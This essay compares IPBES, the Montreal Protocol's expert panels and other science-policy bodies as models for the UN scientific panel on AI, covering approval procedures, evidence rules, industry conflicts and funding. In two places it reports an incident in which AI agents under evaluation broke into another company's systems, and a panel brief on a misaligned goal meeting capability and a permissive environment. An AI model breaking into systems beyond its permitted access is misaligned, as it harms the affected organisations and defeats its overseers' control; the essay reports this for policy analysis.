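# IPBES, the Montreal Protocol panels and the IPIE as models for assessing AI

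## Why do AI debates look beyond the climate panel?

Governments that have to decide about a contested scientific subject often ask a standing body of experts, which officials call a science-policy interface, to assess the research. An assessment is a structured judgement of existing studies, written for decision-makers, and involves no new experiments. The best-known body of this kind is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, and most proposals for an international scientific body on AI start from it. Some people also cite three other models. The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) dates from 2012. Three expert panels advise the states bound by the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a non-governmental organisation registered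 in Zurich, started work in 2023.

The United Nations set up a scientific panel on AI in August 2025, and its design differs from the IPCC's in several ways. Comparisons with older bodies can inform decisions about this panel as well as plans for new ones, because its mandate comes up for review in 2027 and much about how it works is still unsettled.

### The parts such a body usually has

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) wrote *Institutional arrangements and rules of procedure for sessions of the plenary* (2023) for governments that were designing a panel on chemicals, waste and pollution. The paper compares five science-policy interfaces: the IPCC, IPBES, the ozone panels and two of UNEP's own processes, the International Resource Panel and the Global Environment Outlook. All five have the same four kinds of organ. A deciding body makes the major decisions, usually including the work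 programme and the budget. One or more oversight bodies look after administration and scientific quality. Author teams, task forces and committees do most of the assessing, and a secretariat organises the meetings and manages the money.

The five differed most over who sits in the deciding body. In the IPCC and IPBES, it is a plenary, a meeting of all member governments. The ozone panels have no plenary of their own. Their experts decide what the reports contain and then present them to the treaty's parties. The table gives UNEP's figures for 2023.

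| | IPCC | IPBES | Ozone panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding body | Plenary of 195 governments | Plenary of 143 governments | The panels themselves |
| Oversight | Bureau of 34, with an executive committee | Bureau of 10 for administration; expert panel of 25 for science | 10 co-chairs across the three panels |
| Authors and experts | Working groups | Expert groups and task forces | Hundreds on the scientific panel, about 30 on environmental effects, 19 on technology plus some 150 on its committees |
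| Secretariat | 14 staff, Geneva | 23 staff, Bonn | 17 staff, Nairobi |

For each IPCC assessment, governments and observer organisations nominate experts, and the bureau of the relevant working group chooses authors from among them based on expertise, geography and gender balance. The authors then review the published research on a scale few other bodies attempt. One recent assessment had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers. The final step is the summary for policymakers, the short version that most officials read. Government delegates go through it line by line with the scientists and must agree on the wording. Their amendments must be consistent with the full report, but they can influence what the summary stresses or plays down. A full cycle takes five to seven years. The IPCC requires its reports to be "policy-relevant" and never "policy-prescriptive", so they can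 set out the likely effects of a measure but do not recommend one.

Defenders of line-by-line approval say the scientific text is only part of the product. A 2025 working paper from SWP, the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, describes the result as a "politically legitimized consensus" about climate knowledge, and finds much of the value in the discussions that lead up to it. A government that has agreed to each sentence will find it awkward to dispute the science later. But the process takes time and is exposed to politics. Tony Oweke, who used to represent a bloc of 134 developing countries in AI negotiations at the UN, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that IPCC approvals have grown harder as climate change has become more politicised.

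The IPCC is still the default model for new panels, in AI and other fields. The Center for Global Development's *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel*, written for the designers of a panel on antimicrobial resistance, treats the IPCC as a role model for new advisory panels in general.

### Who brought the other bodies into the AI debate

In 2018, France and Canada proposed an "Intergovernmental Panel on AI" modeled on the IPCC, but it became the Global Partnership on AI, a looser forum. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, covers this history and the later proposals, several of which adapt the IPCC model. Kemp and others, for example, wanted a structural assessment every three years, with quick-response reports on special issues in between.

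The same review collects objections to copying the climate panel. Roberts points out that the IPCC followed almost two decades of multilateral climate assessments, whereas AI has no such groundwork and much less agreement on some of the risks. Bak-Coleman and others argue that researchers who study digital technologies often cannot get the data because access is restricted. Climate scientists and ecologists, by contrast, have rich data and well-understood mechanisms. This objection applies to IPBES as much as to the IPCC, so replacing one environmental model with another would not address it.

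*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) made the fullest early use of the other bodies. It proposed a Commission on Frontier AI, an intergovernmental body that would convene experts to establish a scientific position on the opportunities and risks of the most advanced systems. The paper names the IPCC, IPBES and the Scientific Assessment Panel, the ozone panel that studies the atmosphere, as possible models. It takes one specific idea from IPBES, a founding "conceptual framework" that gives scattered fields a common vocabulary, but no specific feature from the ozone panel.

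They also note that there was little research on the risks of advanced AI for the Commission to assess, and suggest that it might have to stimulate some through workshops and published research agendas. If states nominated the experts, as they do for the IPCC, political pressure would be harder to resist without a mature discipline like climate science. Broad representation would make the body more legitimate but agreement harder to reach, in a field where experts disagree even about whether advanced AI could threaten human extinction. They conclude that a Commission, especially a broadly representative one, "may not be able to build scientific consensus effectively". They add that the speed of AI progress may call for "more nimble" panels with less institutional weight.

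That doubt is serious for any body whose authority depends on experts agreeing, but less damaging if the body's job includes reporting where they disagree. Existing rules leave some room for this. The ozone panels work by consensus, but their reports must reflect minority views, and the IPCC records differing views on request.

Later AI literature has not gone much deeper into the alternatives. The Institute for Law & AI's review counts 35 commonly invoked examples across seven types of institution. It names IPBES and the Scientific Assessment Panel in one sentence, as common examples of scientific consensus-building, and doesn't explain how either works. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, a UN University brief from December 2025 (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025), covers IPBES in more detail. It includes IPBES in a table of trade-offs with the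 IPCC and the UN's committee on atomic radiation. It credits IPBES with including Indigenous and local knowledge, and lists more complex assessments and constant fundraising as drawbacks. The brief mentions ozone only in passing, once in a list of subjects that have such bodies and once as an example of a panel under a treaty. Its table needs some care, because it gives the IPCC's "No. of Experts" as 14, which matches UNEP's count of the secretariat and is far below the number of authors.

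Writers on AI who mention the ozone panels seldom analyse them. They also tend to pick the less obvious panel, and perhaps the wrong one. Ho and colleagues and the Institute for Law & AI both single out the panel of atmospheric scientists. Neither includes the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel among its models, although that is the ozone panel that studies a technology and the firms that make it. It advises on substitutes for the chemicals that the treaty controls.

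### The design now in force

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel) on 26 August 2025. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Panel has 40 members who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. They assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI in one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, plus thematic briefs when they see fit. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, lead the Panel. Voluntary contributions fund it, and the resolution requires them to be public.

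The design is unusually compact compared with UNEP's four organs. Under the resolution, the same forty members meet, draft and review, work that the IPCC divides among a plenary, a bureau and several hundred authors. Only the secretariat is separate, and the UN's digital office coordinates it, with staff from the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO.

Governments influence the Panel mainly by appointing its members. More than 2,600 people applied through an open call. According to António Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, the three UN bodies that now staff the secretariat reviewed the candidates. Guterres then recommended forty names, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The Assembly had adopted the founding resolution by consensus, but the United States openly objected to the appointments. The Inquirer, a Philippine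 newspaper, quoted the US representative as refusing to "cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to authoritarian influence, and as criticising "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members. Minkara, writing for the UN Information Center in Washington, notes that their terms run until February 2029, but the Assembly may decide whether to continue the Panel at the 2027 review.

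Once the Panel's members are appointed, governments have no say over its text. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ* states that its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", and the resolution contains no approval step. In May 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) had proposed a different arrangement, in which an advisory council could amend the annual report by a two-thirds majority, approve it by the same margin if consensus failed, and add dissenting footnotes. In the negotiations, Oweke recalls, developing countries wanted governments to have a light channel for giving administrative and governance guidance, and the richer countries "fervently opposed" it. The states also could not agree on detailed operating principles, and they left the Panel without a process for setting its own rules of procedure. In the IPCC and IPBES, the plenary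 sets those rules.

The Panel first met on 3 March 2026 and elected as co-chairs the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of Ho's co-authors, and the journalist Maria Ressa. It published a preliminary report less than four months later, on 1 July, in time for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN meeting at which it must present its findings. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* covers seven domains, from the science of AI to child safety, and warns chiefly that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. It also says that good rules for AI depend on scientific evidence, but that governments that wait for conclusive findings may miss their chance to use them. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that capabilities are "outpacing both scientific understanding and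 governments' ability to adapt".

Two thematic briefs have followed. The first came out on 21 September 2026, in an advance unedited version, and dealt with an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the brief, reports that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and a permissive environment had come together in a real system. The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as reassurance either. In November the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* listed the second brief, on what countries need in order to benefit from AI. The next annual report is due for the second Global Dialogue,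 in New York in May 2027.

The Panel is closely related to the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs, at the British government's request and with advice from an international expert panel. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page, the project dates back to the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, with an interim edition published in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025.

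### Questions to put to each body

The three less familiar models are worth studying for their answers to seven questions, only some of which the UN AI Panel has settled.

1. Who sets the questions? Governments help to define them in the IPCC and IPBES. The UN AI Panel picks the topics of its own briefs, but Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, could find no account of how it had ranked the topics in its first report. They observe that the stress on frontier AI and catastrophic risk mirrors the research agendas of some of its most prominent members.

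2. Who writes, and who picks the writers? Forty people cannot cover the literature as several hundred can, though the Panel may form working groups and consult outside experts informally.

3. Who approves the result? Rigour alone does not secure acceptance. More than 400 experts worked on an international assessment of agricultural science between 2005 and 2008, and the United States, Canada and Australia were among the countries that rejected it.

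4. What counts as evidence? Much of what anyone knows about frontier AI comes from grey literature, meaning reports and data published outside peer-reviewed journals, and often from the developers. Tucker and colleagues note that the preliminary report warns about developers assessing their own systems, yet leans on developers' benchmark scores for its claims about capabilities.

5. What part does industry play? Four of the forty members have their main jobs at large American technology firms, by Oweke's count. Members must disclose conflicts of interest, but Tucker and colleagues found no published declarations for individuals in July 2026, and they want a standing committee with rules on when a member must step aside.

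6. How fast does the body report? An IPBES assessment takes about three years and the UN AI Panel's annual report one. Long cycles leave room for several rounds of outside review, and Oweke warns that the thematic briefs, the Panel's quickest product, get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

7. Who must respond? Nobody has to act on what the UN AI Panel finds. Its annual report goes to a dialogue that lasts up to two days and has no regulatory powers. The ozone panels report to governments that have asked for the advice and have treaty decisions to take.

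## What does IPBES suggest about governments, scope and evidence?

Of the three bodies, IPBES is the most like the IPCC. In both, a plenary of governments approves a short summary of each assessment. Writers on AI who cite IPBES are more interested in how it differs from the IPCC in the way it frames its subject, assembles its teams and decides what counts as evidence.

According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–9 February 2026* (2026), a conference in Paris proposed consultations on a body like IPBES in January 2005, governments founded IPBES in April 2012, and its first assessments appeared in February 2016. IPBES's *Review of the effectiveness of the administrative and scientific functions* (2019), written by an external panel, credits the long negotiations with helping to create a wide sense of ownership. Designers of an AI body cannot wait eleven years, so they need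 to know which parts of the procedure create that sense of ownership and which only cause delay.

### From request to approved summary

An IPBES assessment begins with a request from a government, treaty body or other organisation. Under procedures adopted in 2015, the Bureau, whose members represent the world's regions, and the Multidisciplinary Expert Panel rank the requests by scientific relevance, policy relevance and cost. The plenary then decides which requests, if any, to take up. In February 2026 it followed the two committees' advice to postpone a choice among pollution, poverty, cities and climate change, partly because money was short.

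The next step is scoping, in which experts chosen by the Panel meet in a workshop and draft a chapter-by-chapter outline. They also set out the policy questions, the likely users, the disciplines the authors will need, the cost, and any gaps in knowledge serious enough to hinder the work. The plenary reviews all this before it commits to a full assessment.

Governments and scientific organisations then nominate authors, and the Expert Panel selects them. At most a fifth of the selected authors may be the organisations' nominees, so governments nominate most of the authors but do not choose them. The Panel is meant to balance disciplines, regions and gender among the authors, but has struggled to do so in its own membership. *Midterm review under the rolling work programme up to 2030* (Stott, Tshidada and colleagues, 2025) counted 24 natural scientists and 17 men among the Panel's 25 members.

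A standard IPBES assessment goes through three rounds of review. Outside experts comment on the first draft, governments and experts comment on the second draft and a first version of the summary, and governments alone comment on the final draft. IPBES later publishes the comments and the authors' replies. In the survey by Stott and colleagues, 73% of all respondents called the review effective, but only 56% of authors and fellows, who are closer to the process, did. The authors must also identify dissenting views that have significant support and discuss what minority opinions and contrasting evidence mean for decisions, a duty that would also suit AI assessments.

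At the end of an assessment, the plenary "accepts" the chapters, meaning it finds them comprehensive and balanced without debating the text. "Approving" the summary takes far more work because the plenary does debate its text. According to IPBES's guide for authors, the lead scientists sit on the podium during this debate to defend their findings and advise on any rewording.

The 2019 Global Assessment is a full-scale example of this process. The plenary approved a scoping process in January 2015 and launched the assessment a year later. About 145 authors from 50 countries worked on it for three years, with contributions from 310 others, and drew on about 15,000 sources. A recent IPCC assessment had more authors but used about as many sources. Governments approved the summary in Paris in May 2019. Its best-known finding is that a million species face extinction. Scoping for a second Global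 Assessment began in 2023, and the assessment is due in 2028.

### What a fast track saves

The newest assessment, on business and biodiversity, was the first to use a faster procedure, with less scoping and a single regular round of outside review. According to Future Earth's *IPBES 12th Plenary*, the team had 79 experts from 35 countries and regions. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that they finished in a little over two years, compared with about four for a standard assessment. But the idea for the assessment dates from a 2018 decision under the Convention on Biological Diversity, more than seven years before the work was finished, and the plenary did not approve the scope until July 2022.

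The shortened part had drawbacks. Reviewers sent in more than 6,000 comments. Stott and colleagues heard that the schedule left little time to recruit leaders, exchange ideas among authors or bring in different disciplines, and they recommended a fuller review of the procedure.

The next fast-track report, on how to monitor biodiversity, faces a different delay. Its one regular external review ran from November 2025 to January 2026, as IPBES (2025) had announced, and its authors expect to finish in 2026, but the plenary does not meet again until the second half of 2027. Members have also given governments an additional chance to review the draft. Waiting a year for a meeting does little harm to a report on monitoring biodiversity, but a report on frontier AI could miss several generations of models in that time.

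### A vocabulary agreed in advance

In December 2013, before any assessment was under way, the plenary adopted a conceptual framework, a model of how nature, human institutions and people's quality of life affect one another. Ho and colleagues would borrow this feature to give scattered research on AI a common language.

Choosing a common language can itself cause disputes, as it did in biodiversity research. IPBES adopted the phrase "nature's contributions to people" for what most researchers called "ecosystem services". Supporters of the change, including Sandra Díaz, an editor of the 2019 Global Assessment, thought the older term relied too heavily on ecology and economics and left too little room for culture and Indigenous views of nature. Critics replied that work on ecosystem services already covered these things and that a new label would confuse people. The disagreement never fully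 went away, and IPBES still uses both terms. Its assessment guide says it assesses ecosystem services "through the lens of nature's contribution to people", and its full name still includes "ecosystem services".

The framework also has a practical drawback. Treaty officials told Stott and colleagues that assessments written in IPBES's terminology often need "translation" before officials can use them. Governments may not make decisions using the same terms that help authors combine studies.

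Similar disputes have already arisen over AI. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes how the first international report on AI safety covered only "advanced" and "general-purpose" systems, which left out facial recognition and recommendation algorithms that were already affecting many societies. The report also covered only risks, and the Irish representative on its advisory panel recorded a concern that its tone was "excessively negative". Any framework for AI would have to settle these questions of scope and tone before the evidence came in, and whoever wrote it would have a large influence on every later report.

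A short list of definitions looks more promising than a model of the whole field, because it would be quicker to write and much easier to revise. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, suggest that one working group produce an agreed definition of risk and possible thresholds for judging capabilities.

### Teams that disband

IPBES forms a new expert group for each assessment, which dissolves when the work is over, whereas the IPCC has permanent working groups. This lets IPBES match people to subjects as different as pollination, invasive species and corporate finance. The summary of the business assessment, which IPBES (2026) published in February, lists the asset manager Robeco as well as universities.

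The drawback is that each assessment's technical support unit, the small staff that coordinates its authors, closes six months after the plenary approves the summary, just when governments are starting to use it. Stott and colleagues found that IPBES loses institutional memory this way, and that short contracts and rapid turnover make some units less efficient while they are open. Ordinary authors also tend to drop out of public view after publication, leaving the co-chairs and chapter heads to explain the findings.

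Authors writing about AI have mostly preferred permanent groups. Morse and colleagues propose four, on capabilities and risks, impacts, accessibility, and sustainable development. Each would have 15 to 20 experts, of whom up to three could have ties to industry, and would report every six months. Permanent groups make sense for such frequent reporting, since recruiting a new team could take longer than writing the report. They are less suited to subjects nobody foresaw. The UN AI Panel's first thematic brief dealt with AI agents that broke into another company's systems, an event that would not have appeared on a work plan a year earlier. Temporary author teams supported by permanent staff would keep most of the flexibility to take up such subjects. IPBES's losses come largely from letting its staff go along with its authors.

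### Evidence from outside the journals

IPBES authors may use government reports, other grey literature, unpublished material, and Indigenous and local knowledge, meaning what communities have learned from living with particular land and species. IISD, a research institute that follows the negotiations, reported that the plenary adopted draft procedures in 2016 for bringing this knowledge into assessments. Authors now hold dialogue workshops with people who have this knowledge. In Stott and colleagues' survey, 89% of respondents agreed that IPBES recognises and respects it, although only two members of the Expert Panel had expertise in it.

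For assessing AI, IPBES's conditions for using evidence are more useful than its categories of evidence. Its procedures require authors who use unpublished material to justify doing so, label the material as unpublished, identify its source and make it available to reviewers.

An AI assessment would almost certainly need similar permission, because it has to rely on grey literature. The IPBES conditions would work well for a developer's published safety report, which any reviewer can read, but not for test results that a company shares in confidence, because IPBES opens its reviews to any qualified expert. Pouget and colleagues suggest that trusted intermediaries collect such data and aggregate or anonymise it before publication. Reviewers could then examine the published figures, but they would have to trust the intermediary about the underlying data.

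An AI panel would also depend on different knowledge holders than IPBES does. IPBES has to protect Indigenous communities from people who might misuse the knowledge those communities share. Wealthy firms hold the unpublished AI data and have a commercial interest in how an assessment turns out, so an AI panel would need to worry more about what they select and leave out. The IPBES rules on access and labelling only partly help with this, because reviewers cannot check results that a firm never submitted.

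The experience of people affected by AI systems may be the better parallel to local knowledge. In *Governing Emerging Technologies Globally*, Olugbade and McCarthy use IPBES and the IPCC as case studies of how an AI panel might integrate diverse knowledge and values fairly. They start from the view that such panels are inherently political, no matter how technical their members are.

### How much control governments should have

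IPBES approves its summaries line by line, as the IPCC does. Its procedures define approval as "detailed, line-by-line discussion and agreement by consensus", and delegates spent five days and several evening sessions on the business summary, arguing over subsidies, human rights and how much responsibility companies bear. In the AI literature, Pouget and colleagues wrongly describe this approval as "typically less detailed" than the IPCC's. The confusion may come from the lighter forms of endorsement that IPBES uses for chapters and synthesis reports. Choosing IPBES over the IPCC as a model would therefore not make approving summaries less demanding.

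Participants told Stott and colleagues that line-by-line approval gives the summaries legitimacy and scientific credibility, but also that the sessions were growing more adversarial and that delegates were challenging some of the authors' findings. Governments add material as well as remove it. For example, the business summary mentions "degrowth" and other alternative economic models because members repeatedly asked for this.

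Governments can still dispute an IPBES assessment after the plenary has approved its summary. Third World Network reported that Argentina, at a 2025 meeting of the biodiversity convention's scientific advisers, called recent IPBES assessments unbalanced and too policy-prescriptive. With Brazil and Russia, it proposed that the meeting merely "take note" of them. The plenary had approved both of that cycle's summaries by consensus months before. This is a single episode, but it weakens the argument that governments find it hard to dispute a text they have agreed to.

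Pouget and colleagues argue more broadly that IPBES's flexibility made it less consistent and less relevant to policy. The 2019 review supports the point about relevance. The reviewers found IPBES's science strong but ranked policy support as the least successful of its four functions. They blamed an early focus on producing assessments, the lack of a clear strategy and too little collaboration with partners, rather than too much flexibility. They also objected to treating policy relevance as "a procedural mechanism to keep scientific advice in check", and wanted assessments to offer governments a range of options with the risks of each. Stott and colleagues found that uptake was still weak six years later.

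Pouget and colleagues mainly propose having two reports, because they argue that no single process can be fast, rigorous and inclusive enough. Their paper grew out of a July 2024 workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. Including more countries slows the work, relying on peer review excludes the latest industry data, and letting governments help draft the report wins their support but can dilute the findings. They recommend that the UN produce a broad report every few years on AI's benefits and risks, with states closely involved, as in the IPCC. A separate body, for which they compare several hosts, should publish at least yearly on the risks of advanced AI. Independent scientists would control that text, and governments' role might be limited to endorsing its questions. The UN could formally request the yearly report as an input to its own.

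The UN AI Panel follows neither model, and it is close to something Pouget and colleagues had warned against. They thought a scientist-led process under the UN might dilute the content on AI risks and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving states. The first concern looks misplaced so far, since critics of the Panel's preliminary report said it overemphasized catastrophic risk. It is still unclear whether the Panel will lack legitimacy. The International AI Safety Report exists alongside the Panel's, so there are two reports after all, but scientists control both.

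Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the same dilemma. Heavy government involvement can compromise a panel's credibility, while complete isolation can make its findings irrelevant to policymakers. IPBES manages this by giving governments and experts separate roles in its procedure. The UN AI Panel has no plenary, so its two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs must both write the rules of procedure and administer them. Agreeing the rules and the questions at the start seems the easiest of a plenary's functions to adapt for AI, because it gives states a role without delaying a finished text.

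The 2025 Oxford proposal by Morse and colleagues for an advisory council would keep a government vote on the text but remove the single-country veto. The General Assembly would elect forty states to the council for three-year terms, an arrangement modelled on the governing bodies for civil aviation and nuclear energy. A state that lost a vote could record its dissent in a footnote, much as states attach reservations to treaties. Amendments and final approval would both need a two-thirds majority, so changing a sentence would take 27 votes and 14 states could block a report. In IPBES, a single country that keeps objecting can hold up a summary.

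Voting would be faster than consensus, which is its proponents' argument for it, but it would also allow a large enough bloc to overrule the scientists on a matter of fact. IPBES requires that changes to a summary remain consistent with the underlying chapters, and a council that votes would need that rule even more than a plenary that decides by consensus.

Governments have tried the plenary model again, for a panel on chemicals, waste and pollution, and its early record suggests that the form should not be copied without good reason. When the new panel met in February 2026, at the same time as IPBES, geopolitical tensions complicated its elections and it still lacked basic institutional arrangements, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. The Bulletin suggested that IPBES might produce a report on pollution more quickly than the new panel.

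### Money and members

IPBES depends on voluntary contributions. Reviewers warned in 2019 that it lacked reliable long-term income, and the problem has grown since. In February 2026 its chair, David Obura, told members that they needed to raise $2.5 million a year to close a funding gap. France, Japan and the United Kingdom pledged money at the meeting, but the British pledge for 2026 was £500,000, down from the £1.3 million it contributed in 2025. The plenary noted "with concern" how few members contribute.

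Part of the gap came from the United States, a founding member, which had announced before the meeting that it would withdraw. Six countries had recently joined, and IPBES had 153 members, but the right to approve every line of every summary had not kept the United States in. Its reasons may have had nothing to do with IPBES's procedure, but the withdrawal suggests that designers of an AI body should not expect approval rights alone to secure a sceptical power's participation.

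Like IPBES, the UN AI Panel depends on voluntary funds, but it has no plenary to ask for them. Stott and colleagues advise IPBES to seek private money too, with safeguards for its independence. Doing so would be riskier for the Panel, because many of the richest potential donors are the companies whose products it assesses.

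## What do the Montreal Protocol panels suggest about industry and treaties?

IPBES has to decide how much private money it can safely accept. The Montreal Protocol's technology panel took a bigger risk by recruiting experts from the companies that make and use the chemicals the treaty restricts. Unlike IPBES and the UN AI Panel, it also has the advantage of reporting to governments that have binding obligations and regular decisions to make about them.

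The Protocol, adopted in 1987, controls industrial chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer and cataracts and harms crops. The Protocol first targeted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, and halons, which were used to put out fires. Developing countries got more time to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help cover the cost. The treaty now has 198 parties. The 2016 Kigali Amendment extended it to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), replacements that do not destroy ozone but strongly warm the climate.

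### Three panels and a duty to use them

Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol requires the parties to reassess its controls at least every four years, using current scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. They must convene expert panels at least a year before each reassessment. The experts therefore know that governments have to consider what they write.

The Scientific Assessment Panel covers the atmosphere, the Environmental Effects Assessment Panel covers the consequences for health and nature, and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) covers substitutes, costs and remaining uses. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer*, TEAP has five technical options committees, one each for foams, fire suppression, refrigeration, the fumigant methyl bromide, and medical uses and chemicals. For short jobs it sets up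 task forces, which normally last no more than a year.

Between the four-yearly assessments, the parties put specific questions to the panels through formal decisions. In November 2025, they asked TEAP how much money the treaty's fund would need for 2027–2029. In May 2026, its task force estimated $1.28 billion to $1.76 billion. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026), delegates questioned the task force for days, with the United States calling its scenarios "maximalist" and several developing countries wanting it to include more costs. The delegates then negotiated a list of alternative assumptions for the task force to test. The revised range was $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

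In Kigali in November 2026, the parties agreed on $695 million, nearly half of it unspent money from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat. That is 57% of the low end of TEAP's estimated range. Three years earlier, they had agreed to almost all of TEAP's $1 billion estimate.

Governments can therefore shape TEAP's questions, and even its assumptions, but they do not edit its reports or approve them line by line, as IPBES members do with summaries. TEAP must pass on its committees' final reports unchanged, apart from editorial and factual corrections that the committee's co-chairs accept. A government that dislikes a finding can ask for more analysis or disregard the finding when it negotiates the decision. Excluding governments from the editing keeps political bargaining out of the reports, but it also means that governments have never committed themselves to the findings.

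TEAP is less open than IPBES in other ways. It admits no observers to its meetings and shares drafts only with its members and people it designates. Outsiders can submit information beforehand and comment on final reports, and committee co-chairs must reply, but this is weaker than IPBES's open review of drafts.

### The CFC-11 case

The parties were supposed to end production of CFC-11, once widely used in insulating foam, by 2010. In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* that its concentration in the air was falling only about half as fast as before 2012. Using a simple model, they estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter. Old foam and equipment leak CFC-11, but those leaks could not easily explain a sudden rise, so the team suspected unreported production.

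That July the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that foam manufacturers in China had admitted using CFC-11. In November 2018 the parties asked the Scientific Assessment Panel for more information on the measurements and models behind the estimate, and asked TEAP which kinds of production and use could account for the emissions. TEAP's task force concluded in 2019 that old stocks were an unlikely source and that someone had probably made new CFC-11 for foam. TEAP's question required knowledge of how foam factories work, which atmospheric chemists generally don't have.

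Separately, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40% to 60% of the global rise to eastern China. The Chinese authorities stepped up inspections and prosecutions. Montzka and colleagues later found that global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, close to the 2008–2012 average.

Publicity and Chinese enforcement probably contributed more to this than the panels did, because emissions were already falling when TEAP delivered its final report in September 2019. While governments decided how to respond, the panels gave them a common account of the problem. The original discovery depended on air samples that no manufacturer had supplied or could withhold.

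A current case has gone less well. Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also generate HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) says the panels estimated a gap of 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes between the emissions that industrial data can explain and those that atmospheric measurements imply. TEAP had found no new source that could account for it. One delegation wanted the panels to report in more detail on eastern China, where a discrepancy had appeared around 2015, but others objected and the reference was removed from the decision. A year later the gap remained. The parties encouraged countries to share data voluntarily and asked the Scientific Assessment Panel for more analysis. The panels have no power to make a government inspect its factories, even when they can show that the reported data are inconsistent with measured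 emissions.

For AI, the two cases suggest that a panel needs some evidence beyond the control of the companies it assesses. This is an inference from the ozone record, and it is hard to apply because AI has no counterpart to sampling the air from a remote island. Independent testing of models comes closest, but much of it depends on developers granting access.

### Experts from the regulated industry

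Many of TEAP's experts work for, or advise, companies with a stake in the controlled chemicals or their replacements, so they know things that rarely appear in journals. In July 2026, for example, the fire suppression committee told delegates that supplies of halon 1301 would run out around 2035, give or take four years, although aircraft designs now in production will depend on it for at least 50 years. Other committees reported which inhaler propellants had reached the market and how much manufacturers had expanded their capacity to make substitutes for use in foam.

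Edward Parson's history of the ozone regime, *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), credits the technology assessments with much of the speed of the phase-out. In Parson's account, companies had their own reasons to take part, because their experts learned about solutions to problems they shared with competitors. The panels gave these experts narrow technical questions and had them work with people who could tell when a claim was self-serving.

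TEAP's rules are meant to keep this arrangement honest. Governments nominate its members, and the parties appoint them for up to four years at a time. Either a government or a co-chair can propose a committee member, and the co-chairs make the appointment after consulting the expert's government. About half the members should come from developing countries. Nobody may serve while representing a party, and members must act as individuals and take no instructions from governments, companies or campaign groups.

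Members disclose their interests every year and report any material change within 30 days. They must disclose patents, shares, jobs, consultancies, research grants and advice to governments on the treaty, as well as the interests of a partner or dependant and who pays for their participation. A member may keep commercially confidential information private, but must then declare the omission and stay out of all discussions and decisions on related topics. An AI panel could easily adopt that rule, since its industry members will often have confidentiality agreements.

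Working in the industry does not by itself disqualify anyone. A conflict exists when a reasonable person would think that a current interest significantly impairs a member's objectivity or gives a person or organisation an unfair advantage. Strong opinions do not count as conflicts, and the panel's membership is supposed to balance them. A member with a conflict may have to leave the discussion, or may take part in it but not in the decision, and can still answer colleagues' questions.

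Enforcement is the weak point. If consultation and mediation fail, TEAP can remove a member from a piece of work only if three-quarters of the other members vote to do so. Committee co-chairs can exclude an ordinary committee member, who may then appeal to TEAP, where the same majority applies. Experts who have worked together for a decade may be reluctant to vote against one another. The parties elect the officers who make up the advisory body for these disputes, which brings in some outsiders, but the body can only advise.

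The best-known criticism concerns methyl bromide, a fumigant. Developed countries were due to stop using it in 2005, except for quarantine and similar treatments, but governments could nominate "critical uses" for exemption. They had to show that growers had no feasible alternative and that losing methyl bromide would cause significant market disruption. TEAP's methyl bromide committee reviewed each nomination, and the parties decided. The sociologist Brian Gareau, in *From Precaution to Profit* (2013), argues that the United States used this process to put its strawberry growers' competitive position ahead of protecting the ozone layer. The criticism is aimed at governments and the exemption criteria as well as the experts, who had to take market losses into account. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–11 July 2025* (2025), 2025 was the first year in which no government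 asked for a critical-use exemption.

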